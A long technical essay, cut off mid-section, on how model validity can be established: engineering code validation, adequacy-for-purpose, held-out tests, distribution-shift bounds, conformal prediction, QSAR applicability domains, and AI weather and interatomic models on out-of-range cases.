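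Oberkampf and colleagues describe a blind test in which many groups calculated the efficiency of a NASA compressor rotor. The results scattered by only about ±2 percent, but equally accurate efficiencies came from very different combinations of errors. Efficiency depends on a ratio involving average pressure and temperature, so a code that underestimates both can give the same efficiency as one that overestimates both. These errors might not matter to a customer who needs only the efficiency, but they should matter to one who needs the temperature.

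Codes can also perform poorly on familiar cases. In an exercise on the lift and drag of a standard wing and fuselage, groups submitted 35 calculations, most of them from advanced research codes. After the organisers excluded outliers, the drag results had a standard deviation of 21 counts, where one count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient. Wind-tunnel measurements are thought to be accurate to about 4 counts, and industry wants accuracy to 1 count.

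Organisations that depend on general codes collect tested cases. By 2003 the European network QNET-CFD had gathered 53 cases in six areas, ranging from external aerodynamics to civil construction. A customer can look for a case that resembles their problem, but the coverage is patchy.

Companies also tune their codes by picking whichever modelling option best reproduces the data on their existing products, and then require new versions of the code to give the same results. Oberkampf and colleagues say that nobody should view this as validation, since it only makes the errors cancel for a given set of outputs. Loncaric (2005), in *Validating the Need to Validate Code*, points out that fifty physics models with two free parameters each would give developers 100 parameters to fit to whatever tests the code has to pass, and that a curve fitted to a set of points can be wildly wrong between them.

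### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have reached a similar position about models in general. In *Model Evaluation*, Wendy Parker (2020) argues that evaluators should test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Oreskes and colleagues rejected the word "validation" but allowed that agreement with data could partly confirm a model, which Parker thinks concedes too much. Scientists usually know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to confirm the model as a description of the world. People who believe the data support the model as a whole may also trust its other outputs without good reason.

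She distinguishes two senses of "adequate". A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieved the purpose, perhaps by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if such uses are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the user, method and circumstances as well as the thing modelled. Her example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center follow a set procedure to predict whether the surge will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours, in a climate like today's. If they switched to a worse method of estimating the starting conditions, the same model might stop being adequate.

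Evaluators can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly, by sampling uses of the relevant type and counting successes. The result depends on how large and representative the sample is. Often they can't do this, as with a model of how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a local reactor. They can check how well the model predicts the spread of other materials elsewhere, but if the ground there is flat and the reactor is among hills, good results give only weak support for the model's adequacy at the reactor.

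*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) discusses how climate scientists gave some models from a recent generation less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating some other variables.

The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that evaluators often can't establish whether a model is adequate. For example, nobody can yet show that a climate model will predict long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. Katzav would rather ask whether its results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and that it is easier to show a model is adequate for that purpose. This works as a defence of her view, but a list of possibilities is less useful than a prediction with a margin of error to, say, a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall.

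Roache disagrees with tying validation to purposes at all. D. C. Wilcox evaluated certain turbulence models on flows that move against rising pressure, and Roache sees no reason for a modeller two decades later to repeat the comparison just because the intended use has changed. Anyone can reuse a measured error, which is why shared collections of test cases are worth building. Whether the error is small enough depends on the use. Roache leaves that decision to a later step in the project, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

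### Prompts and input files

One could apply the same reasoning to foundation models by treating the model as the code and the prompt, the text a user gives it, as the input file. The question would then be whether a language model is adequate for a particular use, such as summarising discharge letters at a particular hospital. Asking whether the model is valid would make no more sense than asking whether a fluid-dynamics code is.

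This part of the analogy seems right. Parker intends her account to apply to tools in general, and her point about users and methods fits language models well. A model might be adequate for summarizing medical letters only if a doctor checks every summary against the letter. Good summaries of legal contracts would be limited evidence about its summaries of medical letters, just as good results on wings were limited evidence about the nozzle.

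The analogy also suggests that developers can't do all the evaluation themselves. Wallis (2026) raises a related difficulty in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Using an example from microbiome research, she argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from those who use it. Vendors of general codes and developers of foundation models are in a similar position to the people who generate the data.

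The analogy fails because an input file specifies much more than a prompt does. The nozzle file sets the shape, the gas, the supply pressure, the equations (including the turbulence model) and the output to report. Together these define a mathematical problem, which the code solves approximately. A prompt that asks how much thrust a nozzle will produce doesn't determine whether the answer comes from a textbook formula, a pattern in the training data or a mixture of the two.

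As a result, code verification has no real counterpart. Programmers can check that the software running a neural network multiplies its matrices correctly, but there are no written equations for summarising a letter, so there is no equivalent of sin x to check the summary against. In the nozzle example, verification was the only evidence that carried over in full from one input file to the other.

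The nozzle engineer could also see that 6 MPa was outside the tested range because the pressure was in the file, whereas a prompt doesn't come with a list of the variables that matter. Anyone with the right instrument can measure thrust, but people have to decide what counts as a good summary before they can say whether the model produced one.

In these respects a prompt is more like a manager's request for a calculation than like the input file an engineer writes in response. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, a simulation result, unlike a classical scientific theory, depends partly on the analyst's skill. With a foundation model, much of the analyst's work of turning a request into a definite problem happens inside the model, where a user can see it only partly, if at all. If someone instead uses a language model to write an input file for a conventional code, an engineer can read the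 file and ask the usual questions about the calculation.

How badly the analogy fails depends on the prompt. A fixed prompt that asks whether an email is spam and allows only "yes" or "no" specifies the possible outputs and nearly specifies the standard of success, but it doesn't specify how the model arrives at the answer. Input files can leave things out too. A careless user may accept a default turbulence model without knowing which one it is, but can look it up and find out which flows others have tested it on.

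## Can a boundary be drawn around what a learned model gets right?

Someone who uses a learned model, unlike the nozzle engineer, often has no physics to argue from, because the model gets its behaviour by fitting examples. Statisticians, chemists and machine-learning researchers have developed several substitutes for a domain of validity that don't require physical theory. Each relies on assumptions that hold better for narrow models than for open-ended ones.

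### Testing on held-out data

The standard method is to keep some examples out of training and count the model's mistakes on them. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 16 percent of the held-out emails. Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory, limits how far this figure is likely to be from the filter's true error rate, which is its rate over the whole population that the test emails came from. For a test of n emails,

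P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 1,000 emails this is 0.043, so the true error is within 4.3 percentage points of the measured error, with 95 percent confidence. Franc (2021), in *Empirical Risk*, a lecture at the Czech Technical University in Prague, gives a margin of 13.5 points for 100 examples and 1.4 points for 10,000. In Franc's example, a classifier has a true error of 17 percent. Two tests of ten examples each gave 10 and 20 percent, and a test of 1,000 gave 15.6 percent.

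The inequality doesn't depend on the model's internals, so it applies equally to a short formula and a network with billions of weights. It also holds for any population of emails.

The guarantee assumes that the test emails are independent draws from the population the filter will face in use, and that developers fixed the filter before seeing the test results, since otherwise they could have tuned it to the test. It also covers only the average error. If one email in six is in Portuguese and the rest are in English, a filter with an overall error of 17 percent could be wrong about 2 percent of the English emails and 90 percent of the Portuguese ones. A held-out test therefore gives an error rate for a population but doesn't show which emails within it the filter gets right.

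Even a careful attempt to draw from the same population again can fail. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled pictures, built by closely following the original procedures. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The original CIFAR-10 test has 10,000 images, which gives a margin of error of 1.4 points, so chance can't explain the larger drops. Years of tuning to the old tests are also an unlikely explanation, because later models had more opportunity for such tuning but lost less accuracy than earlier ones. It seems more likely that the new images differed from the old ones in ways nobody intended.

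The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues more generally that rankings of models carry over from one dataset to another much better than their accuracies do. This helps someone choosing between classifiers, but defining a domain of validity requires knowing the accuracy itself.

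### What a change of population can cost

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive a ceiling on the damage. In their main example, a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email (the source, S) and gives it to a new user (the target, T). Let H be the class of filters under consideration, such as all linear filters over a given vocabulary. Then for any filter h in H,

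ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on the source and the target. The divergence d measures how much the change of population can alter the behaviour of filters in H. It is twice the largest change, from source to target, in how often two filters in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single filter in H can achieve.

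The proof compares h with that best joint filter, h*. On the source, h and h* disagree on at most a share ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the emails. Moving to the target increases their disagreement by at most ½d, and h* is wrong on a share ε_T(h*) of the target emails. The sum of these bounds h's error on the target.

Suppose a filter errs on 5 percent of current users' email. Of all pairs of filters, the pair whose disagreement rate changes most disagrees on 10 percent of current users' email and 25 percent of the new user's. If the filter with the lowest combined error on both sets errs on 1 percent of each, the first filter's error rate on the new user's email is at most 5 + 15 + 2 = 22 percent. The true rate might be much lower, because the bound allows for the worst case.

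The company can estimate d without anybody labelling the new user's email as spam or not. Roughly, it trains a classifier to tell source emails from target emails, and the worse this classifier does, the smaller the divergence. But it can't estimate λ without those labels. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small when people mostly agree about what spam is. If the new user wants the newsletters that everybody else reports, the filter may do badly even when the two sets of emails look identical.

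Estimating d also takes a lot of data. The bound for finite samples adds a correction,

4·√((2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of unlabelled emails from each population, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of filters is. For a linear filter over 1,000 words, v is about 1,000, and the correction falls below 10 percentage points only at about 60 million emails from each population. Neural networks are usually far more flexible than that.

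*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the worst pair is hard to find in practice, and that the bounds are useful only where each input has one definite label. In the extreme case where people were evenly split on whether each email was spam, every filter would have an error of one half on both populations. λ would then be 1, and the bound would hold even for a filter that was wrong every time.

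### Margins for single predictions

Conformal prediction attaches a margin to each prediction. Suppose a model predicts boiling points, and chemists have measured its errors on 99 compounds that it wasn't trained on. They rank these errors by size and take the 90th smallest as the margin for the next prediction. If the next compound comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it falls within the margin at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its margin will be wide.

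The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the 100 compounds were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, note that it often fails in deployment, for instance because the data drift over time. Their method can give recent observations more weight when it sets the margin. Coverage then falls much less under drift, though it can still drop below the promised level.

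If the shift is known exactly, the guarantee can be restored in full. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the procedure weights each past case by

w(x, y) = dQ/dP(x, y)

which is how many times more common such a case is in use (Q) than in the calibration data (P). A type of compound that is three times as common in use therefore gets three times the weight. But users rarely know w, and the method helps only where they can estimate it. For a type of compound that was entirely missing from the calibration data there is nothing to reweight.

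### Applicability domains in chemistry

None of these methods shows whether a particular input is too unusual for the model's output to be trusted. Chemists have asked that question for decades about QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) models, which predict a compound's toxicity or potency from its structure. Such a model is often a regression on a few descriptors, numbers such as molecular weight that summarise the structure.

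In November 2004, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members coordinate chemical regulation, set official expectations for models that regulators consider. Its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) state that a model should come with "a defined domain of applicability", a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, measures of fit and predictive power and, ideally, a mechanistic interpretation. The checklist in the OECD (2023) assessment framework still includes the domain of applicability.

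The principles leave the method open, and a common choice is leverage. Let X be a table with one row for each training compound and one column for each descriptor, plus a column of ones for the constant term. A new compound with the row of descriptors x has the leverage

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

This measures how far the compound is from the centre of the training set, allowing for how widely each descriptor varies and how the descriptors vary together. The warning value is

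h* = 3(p + 1)/n

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training compounds. With 50 compounds and 4 descriptors it is 3 × 5/50 = 0.3. The training compounds have an average leverage of (p + 1)/n, here 0.1, so the rule flags a compound at three times the average.

Suppose that two of the four descriptors, say molecular weight and surface area, have a correlation of 0.9. A new compound is 1.5 standard deviations above average in weight, 1.5 below average in surface area, and average in the other two. Each value is ordinary, so a check on each descriptor's range would pass the compound. But its leverage is about 0.94, far above the warning value, because the training set had no compound so heavy with so little surface area.

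Chemists use the result as a filter. *In Silico Prediction of O6-Methylguanine-DNA Methyltransferase Inhibitory Potency of Base Analogs*, a study of compounds that block a DNA-repair enzyme, treats predictions as unreliable for new compounds above the warning value. *Integrated In Silico Discovery of Thymoquinone Analogs Targeting the Keap1–Nrf2 Pathway* uses the same threshold in a search for drugs against amyotrophic lateral sclerosis.

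If the linear model is right, the variance that noise in the training data adds to a prediction is exactly the leverage h times the variance of the noise. But leverage can't detect that the true relationship bends outside the data, or that a new compound has a reactive group that none of the four descriptors records. The band around the softball's drop time had the same fault. The factor of three is also only a convention, so a compound with a leverage of 0.29 isn't noticeably safer than one with 0.31.

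### The convex hull

The most literal version of a validation domain is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the tested points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, a model interpolates on inputs inside the hull and extrapolates on inputs outside it.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that learned models almost never interpolate in this sense. They rely on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier points tends to

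1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d
0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d

The theorem describes a limit, so for any particular d the threshold is only a rough guide. The threshold is about 50 points in 20 dimensions, about 670,000 in 50 dimensions, and about 11 trillion in 100. For comparison, a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 dimensions.

Simulations have a similar problem. It takes at least d + 1 points to enclose any volume in d dimensions, so five validation experiments cannot enclose a region of the input space for a system with twenty varying inputs. Engineers can still work with so few experiments because they know from physics that many of the inputs hardly matter, or matter only in combination.

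Balestriero and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to images, even though images don't fill the space of possible pixel values. They say it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, however few numbers it takes to describe each point. For example, a single number, the angle, describes each point on a circle, but a new point on the circle always lies outside the polygon formed by the others.

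Balestriero and colleagues also tested the internal representation of an image classifier, a list of 512 numbers that it computes for each picture. They picked some of these numbers at random and checked what share of ImageNet test images fell within the hull of the training images. The share was 90 percent with 10 numbers, 26 percent with 20, and 1 percent with 30. Since such classifiers work well anyway, they conclude that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of how a model will perform.

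The circle can also support the opposite conclusion. If points on the rim are described by their angle, a new point lies between two neighbours, and a model that has learned to use the angle is interpolating. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) looks for the equivalent of the angle inside small networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs. The last hidden layer of each network produces 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct the original 128, then fed the reconstruction back into the classifier. Eight numbers, sometimes only four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images.

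Compression can create the appearance of interpolation, though. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular compression methods to the corners of a many-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but in the resulting two-dimensional pictures many appeared to lie among the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy partly answers this concern by showing that the compressed numbers keep what the classifier uses. But he too concludes that the hull is the wrong criterion, because an image can be inside it and still far from every training image. He found that closeness to the training images better predicted whether the classifier would be right.

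The hull doesn't give a usable boundary because in the original space it excludes almost everything, including inputs the model handles well, and in a compressed space it admits almost everything. Both papers also tested images from the same collections as the training images, where a held-out test already gives the error rate. Their experiments therefore don't show whether hulls or distances would identify inputs from other sources.

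### Distance in a learned space

Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) apply that harder test to distance in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The paper's distance method uses the potential's internal representation to find a new structure's nearest neighbours among the training structures, then converts the average distance into an expected error. On familiar kinds of structure, the ranking by distance had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.26 with the ranking by actual error. Two other methods, which train small additional networks on the same representation, reached 0.41 to 0.64.

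Schmid and colleagues also applied the potentials to an unfamiliar problem, small molecules settling on solid surfaces, and tested whether the uncertainty estimates could identify the calculations that had gone wrong. Distance in the learned space did about as well as guessing. They attribute this to cases such as a molecule that has slid to the wrong place on the surface, which is likely to have the same neighbours in that space as one that stayed put.

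Two inputs can nearly coincide in a learned representation if training gave the network no reason to separate them, as with the golf ball and the baseball. A learned space may be the best available, but because it comes from the model itself, differences the model fails to capture are likely to be missing from the distances too.

### Specifying the domains in advance

Scientific machine learning uses learned models to improve or speed up simulations of physical systems. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) adapt engineering practice to this field and ask modellers to specify four domains. In their example, a network learns from a conventional simulation of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland to predict how fast the ice moves, given its thickness and its friction with the ground.

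| Domain | What the modellers predict for the glacier |
|---|---|
| Verification | The whole state of the ice sheet, in simple cases with known solutions |
| Calibration | Surface speed under steady conditions, used to infer the unknown friction |
| Validation | How fast the grounding line, where the ice leaves the ground and begins to float, moved over the last decade |
| Application | The change in the glacier's mass by 2100 |

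The physics gets more complicated and the data get scarcer down the table. Writing down the domains reveals an extrapolation that a single test score does not show, from a decade of observations to the end of the century under a different climate.

Jakeman and colleagues consider a held-out test insufficient even for verification, because it doesn't show how the error changes as modellers add data or enlarge the model. Theory predicts how fast a conventional code's error should shrink, but neural networks mostly lack such theory, and training the same network from a different random start can give a different model. Jakeman and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the training with different data samples and random starts, and reporting how much the error varies.

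They see progress on predictions outside the validation domain for hybrid models with the structure Oliver and colleagues describe. For purely learned models, they say that reliable ways to estimate model-form uncertainty still need significant research.

### When the input is free text

The held-out test transfers best to language models because it needs neither axes nor distances. A hospital that wants a model to summarize discharge letters can test it on 1,000 of last year's letters, drawn at random, and have doctors mark each summary as acceptable or not. The margin is again 4.3 points, provided that next year's letters are like last year's and the doctors agree on what is acceptable.

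For an assistant that accepts any request, it is unclear which requests a test should sample. Past requests reflect what people thought worth asking an earlier model, and people ask for different things as models improve. Evaluators also struggle to keep the test separate from the training data. According to the Max Planck Institute article, language models train on huge collections of web text, so evaluators don't know what the model has already seen.

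The methods for dealing with shift need information that text alone doesn't provide. Unlabeled text is plentiful, which should help to estimate Ben-David's divergence, but the bound is for yes-or-no labels, and a request to make a paragraph clearer has many acceptable answers. Weighted conformal prediction requires knowing how much more common each request is in use than in the calibration data. Most long requests occur only once, so nobody can measure this by counting. Using the four domains of Jakeman and colleagues requires a description of the application domain, which the hospital can give but the developer of a general assistant can't.

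Leverage and the hull can be computed only for inputs that have axes. Software can supply axes for a text by converting it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and can then compute the distance between any two texts. But a request to summarise a letter is worded almost identically to a request to summarise it without the drug doses, even though the two have different standards of success. An English request and its Spanish translation have the same standard despite sharing hardly any words. A good embedding might handle these cases, and distances might then work well for one fixed task.

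A QSAR model predicts one endpoint, so its descriptors can be chosen to suit that endpoint. A language model's endpoint changes with the prompt, which makes it much harder to find a single measure of distance between inputs that works for every task. For example, two discharge letters that differ only in one dose are practically the same if the task is to name the department that sent them. If the task is to check whether the dose is safe, the difference matters, and a model that is right about the first letter may be wrong about the second.

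## What happens when scientific foundation models leave their training data?

A general-purpose language model has a far broader scope than a QSAR model, and nobody fixed in advance its inputs or what would count as a good answer. When it does badly on something unfamiliar, it is hard to tell whether its breadth or its open-endedness is responsible. Researchers can study the effect of breadth alone in scientific foundation models, which serve one field such as weather or atomic forces.

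In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models for Meta on about 500 million arrangements of atoms from molecules, crystals, catalysts and porous materials. Each model takes the atoms' positions and elements and, optionally, the total charge and spin, and predicts the energy of the arrangement, from which the forces on the atoms follow. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the result of density functional theory (DFT), a standard way of calculating energies from quantum mechanics, for the same atoms.

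AI weather models have an equally well-defined task. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state on a global grid, and forecasters can later compare the prediction with the actual weather. The term "foundation model" fits them more loosely because they perform only one task, though they do so for every region and season and for many variables. In both fields, evaluators can test a model on conditions missing from its training data and still know what it should have predicted.

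### Weather beyond the record

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines old observations with a weather model. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested such models on weather more extreme than anything ERA5 contained for the same place and month. They compared three neural networks (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES calculates the weather from equations for atmospheric motion.

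For each point s on a grid over land (without Antarctica) and each calendar month m, they looked up the highest temperature in ERA5:

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m from 1979 to 2017

Any temperature above r in the test year counted as a heat record, and cold and wind records were defined in the same way. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can cover many grid points for several days, so there were far fewer separate events.

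Over all of 2020, the three AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. This difference doesn't show up in the yearly average because only about one in a thousand observations was a heat record.

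When the weather broke records, the AI models mostly underestimated the heat, cold or wind. At a lead time of two days, their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. The errors of HRES grew much less. The three AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

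The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), keeps these conclusions but adds that HRES also slightly underestimates heat records. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the equations in HRES, which still apply when a record is exceeded. Co-author Erich Fischer told Carbon Brief that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based forecasts too quickly.

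### Why an average looks timid

Several groups replied in 2026 that muted forecasts of extremes don't show an inability to extrapolate. GraphCast and similar models issue a single forecast, and their developers train them largely to minimise squared error. If Y is the temperature that will occur, the expected squared error of a forecast x is

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − E[Y])² + Var(Y)

Only the first term depends on x, so the best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature in a town two days from now follows a bell curve with an average of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 38°C. The best forecast is 36°C. Over many such days the record will sometimes fall, and on those days the forecast will have been too low:

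| Days counted | Share of days | Average temperature | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 38°C (record broken) | 16% | 39.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 39°C | 7% | 39.9°C | 3.9°C |
| Above 40°C | 2% | 40.7°C | 4.7°C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, the same pattern Zhang and colleagues found. Yet the forecaster in this example knows the exact probability of every temperature, including those above the record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that growing underprediction alone is not evidence of a ceiling.

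HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, not an average, so it sometimes overshoots and sometimes forecasts a record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, conclude that comparing it on record days with a forecast that is an average mistakes a difference in forecast type for a difference in quality.

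One result in the original study supports them. Zhang and colleagues also tested an operational version of GraphCast, whose developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021. Although that period includes the test year, 2020, HRES still did better on that year's records. If the model underestimates extremes that were in its tuning data, extrapolation can't be the whole explanation.

Averaging may not account for everything either. Its effect should be smallest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain, but HRES had its largest advantage there. For temperature, the choice of reference may explain part of that advantage. Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting conditions, which is standard practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020 at a lead time of two days, with the forecasts and events held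 fixed. On heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when every model was judged against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when every model was judged against HRES's starting conditions. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts representing the range of possible outcomes. Forecasting centres have long done the same with physics-based models, running them many times from slightly different starting points. Evaluators can therefore check whether either kind of system gave a record-breaking event a realistic probability.

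Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24 percent better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 percent better. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. Weather station measurements gave similar results. A routine statistical correction reduced the share of records hotter than every member of the physics ensemble to the AI systems' level, but the physics ensemble's Brier score was still worse.

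Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year, and also went further beyond the old records. They measured depth in units of s, the typical year-to-year variation of a month's extreme at that place, and set the threshold at u = r + k·s. At k = 0 the threshold is the record itself, and at k = 2 it is far above it. Their main score is

∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

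where F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the temperature that occurred, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The score considers only temperatures above the threshold, but it counts every day, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses.

In forecasts two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physics ensemble on heat at k = 0, and 55 to 62 percent better at k = 2. The larger gain at k = 2 is not strong evidence against a ceiling, because much of it came from days without such heat. The physics ensemble forecast heat at k = 2 about eight times as often as it occurred, and the AI systems did well largely by raising fewer false alarms. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, some of them probably neighbouring points in one heatwave. In those cases, WeatherNext 2's overall forecast was 18 percent worse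 than the physics ensemble's on a related score.

The cold records are better evidence that the AI systems can forecast deep records when they occur. All four systems had lower losses than the physics ensemble on the 203 cases at k = 2. For wind, the advantage of most AI systems shrank at deeper thresholds and longer lead times, and the smallest system did worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

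Some of the older comparisons also depend on the choice of score. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the first author of the original study, found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that single-forecast AI models lose points mostly by missing extremes, while HRES loses them mostly through false alarms. An evaluation restricted to observed records ignores false alarms, while one common alternative penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Neither choice is neutral, and an emergency planner might weigh the two errors differently.

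Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to separate how informative a forecast is from the magnitude it predicts. They replaced each single forecast with a distribution of outcomes fitted to the model's forecasts and the observed weather, requiring only that a higher forecast give a higher distribution. A model that is always three degrees too low on hot days is not penalized if its hotter forecasts still come before hotter days. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including for record-breaking events. But the fit used the evaluation data, so it shows what a forecast could have contributed, and no forecaster could have issued those distributions in advance.

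Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, built 50-member ensembles from three single-forecast models by perturbing their starting conditions. These ensembles narrowed but didn't close the gap to the physics ensemble or to an AI system trained to give probabilities.

### Extrapolating, or transferring from elsewhere

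The replies successfully challenge the claim that muted forecasts show AI models are structurally unable to extrapolate. As Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge, the replies don't establish that the models do extrapolate. A new local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. For example, 40°C would be extraordinary in London but ordinary in Baghdad. The atmosphere can also be in a state unlike any in the training data without breaking a record.

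According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the archived 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Wessel and colleagues counted anything above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, so some of their records may fall within the range of that model's training data, even at the same location.

Computing a convex hull is impractical with so many variables, so Zhang and colleagues used a simpler definition. They counted a case as outside the training data if even one variable exceeded its earlier range at that place. This definition applies to the weather being forecast, but the model's input is the weather some days earlier, which may have been unremarkable.

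Two cases that Zhang and colleagues cite give limited support to the view that AI weather models can transfer a pattern from one place to another more easily than they can extrapolate to a pattern that occurred nowhere in their training data. In April 2024 Dubai had rainfall without local precedent, and GraphCast forecast it well, possibly because the underlying air movements resembled those of past extremes in other regions. FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, forecast extreme tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms. Withholding them should have mattered much less if the model could have worked out their behaviour from weaker storms.

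Whether a storm falls inside the training range then depends on which variables describe it. Dubai's storm was outside the range for local rainfall but perhaps inside it for atmospheric dynamics, much as the golf ball was outside the tested range of radius and density but inside the range of their product. An equation showed that the product was the relevant variable for the golf ball, but nobody has an equation that shows which variables GraphCast uses.

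### What a universal interatomic potential does

Interatomic potentials, like those that Schmid and colleagues tested, make it possible to simulate atoms in motion. If E is the energy that the potential predicts for a group of atoms and rᵢ the position of atom i, the force on that atom is

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

A program can then simulate how a material melts, breaks or reacts by repeatedly moving each atom a tiny step and recalculating the forces. This is slow with DFT because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as long. With a learned potential, doubling the atoms only about doubles the time.

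Chemists used to fit a separate potential for each material, but a single universal potential covers most of the periodic table. The training data for one such model, UMA, contain nearly every pair of non-radioactive elements. Wood and colleagues report that UMA matches or beats specialised models on many tests without adjustment.

Their results also show that the label "out-of-distribution" gives little indication of how large a model's error will be. In predicting how strongly molecules stick to catalysts, UMA's medium-sized model had an average error of 32 millielectronvolts (meV) on familiar cases and 46 meV on a set built to be unfamiliar. Both are well within the 100 meV that Wood and colleagues suggest as a rough target for practical use. On unfamiliar porous crystals, the error was 294 meV, almost three times the target.

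All these errors measure disagreement with DFT, which is itself an approximation, so a potential can match its reference perfectly and still be wrong about a material for which the reference is poor. DFT settings also differ between fields, so a UMA user has to specify which of five datasets' settings the model should imitate.

### Splitting crystals

The energy needed to split a crystal along a plane affects how materials fracture and how well they work as catalysts. Mehdizadeh and Schindler (2025), in *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, used it to test 19 universal potentials on 36,718 surfaces of metallic compounds. None of the models had trained on this dataset. The cleavage energy is

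E_cleavage = (E_slab − n·E_bulk) / 2A

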